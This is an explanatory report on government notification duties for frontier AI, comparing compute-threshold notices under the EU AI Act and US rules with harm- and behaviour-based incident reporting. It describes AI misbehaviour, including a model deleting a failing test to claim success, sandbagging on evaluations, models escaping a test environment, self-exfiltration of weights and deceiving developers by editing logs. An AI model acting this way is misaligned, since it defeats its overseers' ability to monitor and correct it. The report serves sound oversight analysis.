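# Notifying governments when an AI model crosses a capability threshold, compared with reporting after harm or misbehaviour

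## What kinds of event can oblige an AI developer to notify a government?

A notification duty legally obliges a company to tell a public authority about something it has made, done or seen. Since 2023, governments have begun to write such duties for developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some duties start when a model reaches a certain size or ability, before anything has gone wrong. Others start when someone gets hurt, or when a model does something its developer never wanted. The starting event matters especially for the danger of a model acting against its developer's intentions, because the developer is often the only one who can see it.

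Developers know far more about their models than governments do. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, companies mostly keep to themselves what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and what their internal tests found. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

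### Misalignment and training compute

Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer did not intend and would not accept. A coding model that deletes a failing test so that it can report success is an example, even if the user is not harmed.

This definition does not require harm, and current usage in the field leans the same way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much safety research uses a simpler notion of alignment, which is making sure that AI behaves as intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites recent working definitions from the developer OpenAI and the evaluation group METR that count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. The same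 paper warns against inferring misalignment from a bad result, which it likens to reasoning from hindsight. The warning seems right, because a model that does exactly what its developer built it to do can still injure people if someone installs it in the wrong place, and a misaligned model may run for months without hurting anybody.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about five weeks to reach 10^25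 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs would take longer because their chips run below the rated speed.

Those two numbers recur in the law as compute thresholds, which are set at an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is instead based on what tests show a model can do. Lawmakers chose compute because more of it has tended to produce a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

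### Threshold, harm and behaviour triggers

British safety law offers a homely example of each kind of starting event.

Under a threshold trigger, the duty to notify starts when a model crosses a compute or capability threshold, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Chemical stores in Britain have been subject to a similar rule for decades. According to *Notification and marking of sites* (1990), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, anyone whose site holds 25 tonnes or more of dangerous substances must notify the fire authority and the safety regulator, even if nothing has leaked. According to Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service's *Dangerous Substances Notification (NAMOS)*, the purpose is to ensure that firefighters called to an emergency already know what may be on the site. The duty also covers sites that are expected to hold 25 tonnes, so notification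 can come before the chemicals arrive.

Under a harm trigger, the duty to notify starts when death, injury, damage or a similar loss has occurred. For example, employers in Britain must report, among other incidents, a work accident that kills someone, breaks a bone other than a finger, thumb or toe, or keeps a worker from normal duties for more than seven days in a row (HSE, *Types of reportable incidents*).

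Under a behaviour trigger, the duty to notify starts when somebody sees a model act in a specified way, even if no harm results. Similarly, a registered gas engineer who finds a dangerous boiler must report it even if nobody has been hurt. Laboratories must also report any incident that "could have resulted" in the escape of a dangerous biological agent, according to HSE's *Dangerous occurrences*.

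The three rules depend on different people noticing different things. A threshold trigger needs only a count or a test result, which the developer can produce on its own schedule. A harm trigger works only if people discover the harm and connect it with the model, which may be hard if the damage is slow or far away. A behaviour trigger needs an observer who is watching closely enough to see the act and who recognises it as misbehaviour. That observer is very often an employee of the company that built the model, and so may have more to lose by reporting than the gas engineer, who usually did not make the boiler and loses little by condemning it.

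### Deciding who is covered and deciding when to report

A statute can use a numerical threshold as a scope rule, which decides which developers or models the law covers, as a reporting trigger, which obliges a developer to send a notification when its model reaches the threshold, or as both. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that, under the British rules on major accident hazards, the quantity of dangerous substances on a site determines which set of duties applies, and every operator above the lower threshold must also send the authorities basic details.

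Most frontier AI laws use compute only to set their scope. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is typical. It uses training compute to help define a frontier model, but developers need not notify the state when a model passes the threshold. They must report "critical safety incidents", a set of events listed in the law. The largest developers must also send the state summaries, on a quarterly schedule, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that California has no register of the developers it covers. New York's RAISE Act comes closer to creating one. As they describe it, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the developers,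 but not which models they run internally or how capable those models are.

The gap matters because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a regulator cannot demand facts such as the training compute of a company's models until it has shown that the law applies to the company, and it needs those facts to show this. Their clearest case is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress that would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Officials can send such a demand only to a company they already know about.

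A rule that requires notice when a model crosses a capability threshold makes the developer tell the government without being asked. Few instruments provide for this kind of notice. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it, and US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement tied to a classified test of cyber capability.

### The proposals of 2023 and Executive Order 14110

In an early proposal from July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called for "registration and reporting requirements" to give regulators a view into frontier development. The group behind it included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and policy institutes. They argued for acting early because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so nobody can say in advance which model will have them, and because a released model can spread quickly. Within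 about a week of Meta's announcement of its model LLaMA in February 2023, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. A rule that waits for proof of danger may therefore come too late to contain a model. The proposal covered models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, and suggested a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify them. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a regulation. They also suggested that companies might have to report accidents above a certain severity, which would add a trigger based on harm to the one based on capability.

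Three months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which brought a compute threshold into force in the United States. The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, is clearer than most summaries about what companies had to report and when.

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty on companies within 90 days, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The duty covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these largely by capability, as broadly trained models that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. One of its three examples was the "evasion of human control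 or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is close to the concern about misalignment. In practice, though, coverage depended on training compute. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences such as DNA.

A covered company had to give the government three sorts of information:

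- its ongoing or planned training activities, and how it protected them against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers set out to find a model's flaws, together with the safety measures taken in response.

Until official testing guidance existed, the test results a company reported had to include any it already had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. Anyone with a very large computing cluster, defined as one theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second, had a parallel reporting duty. At full speed, such a cluster would take a model's training past 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The reporting section did not require anyone to report accidents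 or misbehaviour outside testing.

The order's text alone does not make clear whether companies had to give the first notice before a training run or after it. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" and include their plans, but the compute threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than a set amount of compute.

The Commerce Department chose early notice. It sent a mandatory survey to the companies concerned on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a standing rule (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Notice could come up to six months before training began, or after it began if a company planned and started a run between two filing dates. The department would then send questions about the training, the weights and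 the red-team results, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological data.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it noted that the compute threshold lay above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that the paperwork would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the 2023 order compelled developers to share test results but did not encourage them to let the government examine the models before sale.

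### Four yardsticks for comparing triggers

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding, with little effort, the models that deserve a closer look. The properties they weigh suggest four questions to ask about any trigger.

**Lead time** is the time between the event that triggers a notification and the harm the notification should warn of. A compute threshold can trigger notification before the model exists. A harm trigger gives no lead time for the injury that sets it off, so the notification can warn only of later injuries.

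A **miss** occurs when a model is misaligned but does not set off the trigger. Similarly, the 25-tonne rule does not cover a shed holding 24 tonnes of explosives.

**False alarms** are cases in which the trigger fires and nothing is wrong, as when a warehouse holds 30 tonnes for forty years without incident. Lowering a numerical threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold may catch too many models and a high one too few. A false alarm is a small burden if the developer only has to fill in a form, but a larger one if it has to suspend a release.

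**Ease of gaming** is how readily a developer can keep a trigger from firing without making the model any safer. A site owner who splits 40 tonnes of chemicals between two addresses has gamed the rule, but cutting the stock to 20 tonnes would not be gaming, because it reduces the danger. Heim and Koessler argue similarly that a developer who trains with less compute will generally end up with a less capable and so less risky model. A developer can game a behaviour trigger by not looking for misbehaviour, because it will then have none to report. With capability tests, the gaming may come from the model rather than the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested.

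## How does the EU's duty to notify at a threshold work?

The EU AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems with particular uses, such as hiring or policing. One chapter concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The law calls a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market its "provider", wherever the company is based. Providers have had to comply with this chapter since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office.

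Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), and Article 52 governs how the Commission learns of them. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Its examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models", which comes close to misalignment. Loss of control is therefore one of the reasons for the class, although no step in the notification procedure measures that risk.

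### The legal test is capability, and compute raises a presumption

A model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Neither condition mentions compute, but the law presumes, under Article 51(2), that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

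Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption that a model meets the legal definition, and the provider has the burden of disproving it. A model that matched the best in the world with half that much compute would meet the definition without raising the presumption. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, calls for an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the passage.

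Article 52 ties the duty to notify to the capability condition. Read literally, it would require a provider to notify the Commission as soon as it knew that its model matched the most capable models, however little compute went into it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the duty more narrowly. Until the Commission adopts further indicators through secondary legislation, a provider must notify only if its model passes or will pass 10^25 FLOP, or results from a large modification of a model already in the systemic-risk class. The Commission's list of frequently asked questions states that a provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP need not notify unless the Commission has designated the model.

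The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider whose unusually efficient model matches the most advanced models may therefore have a legal duty to notify. But the Commission, the only authority that could penalise it for not notifying, has said it does not expect notice in such cases, so in practice the EU's threshold is a compute threshold.

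### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", so they can start before the model exists.

According to Recital 112, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider can know before it finishes training that it will cross the threshold, because large training runs take a lot of planning and companies reserve the computing power in advance. Early notice lets the AI Office see which models are coming and providers start talking to it. Under the recital, this is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because protective measures may be harder to apply after release, once copies have spread as LLaMA's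 did.

Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate all the compute the model will use. It should do this before starting the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider should notify within two weeks. Otherwise, the provider should keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model remains in use, and notify if the total crosses the threshold or looks likely to.

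One weakness of the procedure is that it requires an estimate before the training run but sets no date for making it, so a company that makes the estimate the evening before can argue that it has until the fourteenth day of training to notify. Recital 112 suggests a counterargument, which is that a company that reserved the chips months earlier already knew it would cross the threshold. But "becomes known" depends on what people inside the company understood and when, which an outsider would find hard to prove. The quarterly filings that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have avoided some of this difficulty.

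### Which compute counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants a provider to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, not just the main training run. This includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after pre-training. Compute spent on making synthetic data (text or other material that an AI model generates for training) also counts, even if the provider discards the data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. If it builds on an earlier model's weights or merges several models into one, it must also count the compute that produced those models' weights.

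The guidelines leave out several other kinds of compute:

- testing, including red-teaming, because it does not make the model more capable;
- exploratory research whose only product is what people learned from it;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs serve to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during training.

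If compute used for red-teaming counted toward the threshold, a developer near it would have a reason to test less. Excluding the compute used to train parent models is harder to justify, because a small model can get much of its ability from the larger model used to train it.

Providers may estimate the total in any way they like, provided that in their best judgement the figure is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The second works from the design of the model. For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, it comes down to

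C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut text. The 6 is a count of operations. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

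### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so the company does not have to give notice. The model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so the company would have to give notice if it trained on 17 trillion, which takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

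A plan to train on 15 trillion tokens leaves less room under the 10^25 FLOP threshold than it seems to. Suppose that after pre-training, the company has its model generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text and trains it on the best trillion. Generating text uses only the forward pass, so it takes 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected trillion takes another 6 × 10^23. The total rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The compute used to generate the four trillion discarded tokens counts towards this total. Without it, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and the company would not have to notify.

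Suppose that training starts on 1 April on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The guidelines' sample calculation for that chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the 17-trillion-token run takes just under 24 days and ends on 24 April. The deadline for notifying depends on when the company knows that it will cross the threshold.

| What the company does | It knows on | Latest date for notice |
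|---|---|---|
| Plans for 17 trillion tokens and estimates compute a month ahead | 1 March | 15 March, 17 days before training starts |
| Plans for 17 trillion tokens but makes its estimate on the last day | 31 March | 14 April, in the middle of training |
| Plans for 15 trillion tokens, then decides during the run to go to 17 trillion | 10 April | 24 April, the day training ends |
| Trains on 15 trillion tokens, then decides to add the synthetic text | 1 June | 15 June, perhaps after release |
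| Trains on 15 trillion tokens and stops there | never | none |

A threshold trigger gives early notice only if the developer's plans are firm. The notice's lead time before the end of training falls from 40 days in the first row to zero in the third. The second row relies on the company's own account of when it knew. In the fourth row, the notice comes after pre-training ends and may come after customers have begun using the model.

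Near the threshold, the 30% margin means a company can honestly report nothing about a model that has in fact crossed it. An estimate of 9 × 10^24, for example, is acceptable if the true figure is anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. Rounding causes a smaller problem. The Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits, so 1.02 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25, and the model appears to equal the threshold, which the law requires it to exceed.

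### New versions and modified models

Developers often train one large base model and then release improved versions of it under new names. The European Commission treats everything that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model under the Act. It explains that nobody has yet found a good boundary between modifications that matter and those that do not, and that the broad rule at least gives legal certainty. It accepts that a product sold as new may not be a new model in law, and that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it is.

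A provider that has notified a model therefore seems to owe no second notice when further training makes the model more capable or changes how it behaves. This matters for misalignment because later training can introduce a fault that the base model did not have. The duties that apply to this class of models continue through all versions, but the notice applies to a single point in the model's lifecycle, often an early one.

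When another company modifies the model, the guidelines treat that company as a provider in its own right only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified one is too, and the company that modified it must notify. The Commission reasons that the first provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

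The model in the example took 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 5.7 trillion more tokens. The Commission admits that few modifications come near this and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. If the modifying company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. For a very large original model, this is much lower than the threshold that would apply if the company knew the figure.

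The two rules together seem to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the first company's own model is still below the threshold, and the second company has added less than a third of the original compute, so neither would ordinarily have to notify. The Commission could still decide to add the model to the class, if it knew about it.

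### How a provider can contest the presumption

A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue, when it sends its notice, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It will usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects evidence of the model's current or expected capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, and the tools it will use. The arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption of systemic risk.

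The Commission judges whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with others at the time of notification, so the standard changes over time. It also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25. The provider of a model at 1.02 × 10^25 would therefore have a fair case that it is not among the most advanced if rival models had used twenty times as much compute, while the provider of a model at 2 × 10^26 would have a poor one.

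A provider cannot keep a capable model out of the systemic-risk class by arguing that safeguards have made it safe. The Commission considers that a model with effective safeguards still presents systemic risk, which the provider is managing. Presumably the provider also cannot argue that training has made the model reliably well behaved. The rule seems sensible, because a provider has the most reason to be optimistic about its own model. If its assurance of good behaviour were enough to leave the class, the authority would lose sight of the models whose behaviour it most needs to check.

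A provider that contests the classification must still meet all its obligations while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts them, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the Commission based its decision on misleading or substantially incomplete information.

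### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision, called a designation. It can do so for two reasons, and the reason determines when the provider's obligations start to apply.

If a provider doesn't notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out. The obligations then apply retrospectively from when the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider for failing to notify. Failing to notify therefore doesn't legally postpone the obligations, although it may delay compliance in practice.

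The Commission may also designate a model under Annex XIII of the Act if it has not crossed the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. The obligations then apply from the day the Commission informs the provider. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the compute used for training and the kinds of input and output, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a client note by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission's questions and answers add capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission says that the level of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which act on their surroundings instead of only answering questions.

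Autonomy is the criterion most relevant to misalignment, because a model that can act for hours without supervision can do more damage if it pursues a bad goal. But autonomy is still a measure of capability, and none of the criteria these sources name covers whether a model has deceived its testers or exceeded its instructions.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel has 60 members and first met shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The alert route is therefore very unlikely to have worked before then.

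A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII must wait at least six months after the decision before asking it to reconsider. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### What the notice contains and what follows from it

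The notice is short. The provider must show that its model meets the condition, and the Commission wants in particular the estimated compute and a description of how the provider arrived at it. For the model in the example, the notice would mainly give the figure 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and state that the company multiplied six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

The notice does not have to describe anything the model has done. If the provider sends it during planning, the model does not exist yet. Even after training, the provider does not have to include test results or report deception or disobedience during testing. Only a provider that contests the classification has to send evidence about the model itself, and that evidence concerns its capabilities. President Biden's 2023 order required considerably more, including red-team results.

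The EU reaches some of those matters through Article 55, which gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-team tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that its development, release or use may create at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and intrusion.

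These duties apply because the model belongs to the class, so a provider cannot postpone them by failing to notify. The notice gives the AI Office a name and a reason to start asking questions. Whether the office then learns of misalignment depends on what the provider's own tests find, what the office asks, and the separate rules for reporting serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet the four duties. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

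A compute notice would do little to help with misconduct. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office would have learned from an Article 52 notice that the models were large, but not that they had broken into Hugging Face, because Article 52 does not require that kind of information.

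### From dialogue to enforcement

The duty to notify existed for a year before the Commission could punish providers for ignoring it. Providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, with a view to later release, had two weeks from that date to notify. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office has since received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The office describes these dialogues as its tool of first choice and expects to intensify them. It does not report how many notices it received, so its account is evidence that companies have been talking to the office, but not that all of them notified on time.

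Dialogue had not given the Commission access to Claude Mythos by May 2026, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). The Commission had tried for weeks and had met with Anthropic four or five times. Anthropic had announced the model in April as a potential threat to cybersecurity worldwide. The Commission therefore knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do, which is more than it would have learned from a compute notice, but it could not yet compel the company to do anything.

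The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

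The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a further regulation in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission may examine a model. The Commission may ask for access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and it may have the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing. In urgent cases, it can act on preliminary evidence of a breach and order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission could use these powers to uncover misaligned behaviour that would not appear in a notice, but it has to decide to use them, and the only basis the notice provides for that decision is the model's size.

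On 24 August, three weeks after gaining the powers, the AI Office took its first formal action by sending requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer, was in a position to know because Mätzler's firm represents such providers before the authorities.

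Some notices may not be due yet, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts all of a provider's versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in late 2026 can benefit from the transition period if its base model is old enough.

### Whether a public list exists

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission does not appear to have published one. Its page on the article, updated to 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its announcement of the start of enforcement mentions neither a list nor a designation. In May, Schaefer reported that the Commission had not yet used its power to designate. The Commission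 may have made a designation that it kept confidential or has published since, but there is no good evidence that it has designated any model.

A model that crosses 10^25 enters the class automatically, so the class can have members even though there have been no designations. The AI Office evidently has some idea which companies have models in it, since it sent certain companies the additional questions in August. But without a published list, researchers, customers and other governments cannot check which companies have notified or point out a missing model.

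## How do harm and behaviour triggers work in current law?

An Article 52 notice gives the AI Office the name and size of a large model. Governments rely on duties to report events after they happen to find out that something has gone wrong with one. The EU has had such a duty since August 2025 and California since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. Most of the events these laws list are harms. Only the state laws clearly require developers to report a kind of misbehaviour even if it hurts nobody.

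### Serious incidents in the EU

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under *Recital 115*, this duty applies if developing or using a model causes a serious incident despite efforts to prevent one.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. In the definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an AI system's malfunction or other incident must lead "directly or indirectly" to one of these harms:

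- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under a harm trigger, a single death is enough to require a report, whatever caused the model's behaviour. A provider would have to report a death caused by a model that worked as its designers intended, but would not have to report a model that lied to its testers without hurting anyone.

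DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance that September, but it covers a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes Article 55. Model providers therefore have to rely mainly on the voluntary Code of Practice.

The Code's incident rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, put numbers on "without undue delay". A company that signs the Code commits to sending a first report within:

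- two days, if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the removal of model weights from secure storage;
- ten days, if it led to a death;
- fifteen days, if it led to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

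The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, and the company does not need proof. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the available evidence and the company's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, describing the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. An official looking for misalignment would probably learn most from that analysis, but it may arrive months after the first report.

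The five-day deadline comes closest to a behaviour trigger. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "(self-)exfiltration" to include a model's transfer of its own weights out of secure storage. A model that copied itself to an outside server would therefore seem to start the five days even if it did no other damage. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches among its harms, and under the glossary that definition prevails over any competing reading. The Code does not settle whether a harmless escape is a serious incident. A provider could argue that it is not, and the AI Office could reply that the loss of the weights is itself serious harm to property.

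The Code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Providers have to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected with an incident that did happen. The British rule for laboratories is stricter, because a near miss alone triggers the duty to report.

### Critical safety incidents in three US states

The three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It appears in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. It covers:

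- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's deception of its developer, under conditions that narrow the category considerably.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

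*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that every category except deception requires actual harm. The amount of harm required varies oddly between categories. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if the model breaks one person's arm, but none of the harm categories seems to apply if the model destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody. In New York and Illinois, a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold.

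### Deception as a behaviour trigger

A model's conduct falls into the deception category only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The conduct must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The requirement that the model deceive its developer leaves out a model that lies only to customers, and one that breaks its limits openly. The exception for tests is reasonable because testers routinely provoke models into deceiving them, and every successful test of this kind might otherwise lead to a report. But a developer is most likely to catch deception in those tests, so the exception keeps some of the best evidence out of the reporting system. The exception does not cover every test. Arnold and Llerena argue that a test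 of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception, so deception found during one may still count.

Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. A developer that finds its model has tampered with a log would have to link the tampering to a possible event that kills more than 50 people or destroys a billion dollars of property. A model's ability to act on its own makes such an event more likely, but they note that most capability improvements do too.

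The table shows how the EU and state rules would apply to some invented cases, assuming that the model is large enough for all the rules to cover it and that the provider has signed the EU Code.

| What the model does | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a log to hide from its developer that it skipped a safety check | No report, because no listed harm occurs | Report only if the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
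| Openly ignores an order to stop, without hurting anyone | No report | No report, because there is no deception or injury |
| Copies its weights to an outside server, without hurting anyone | Report within five days, if the breach counts as a serious incident | Report only if the deception category applies |
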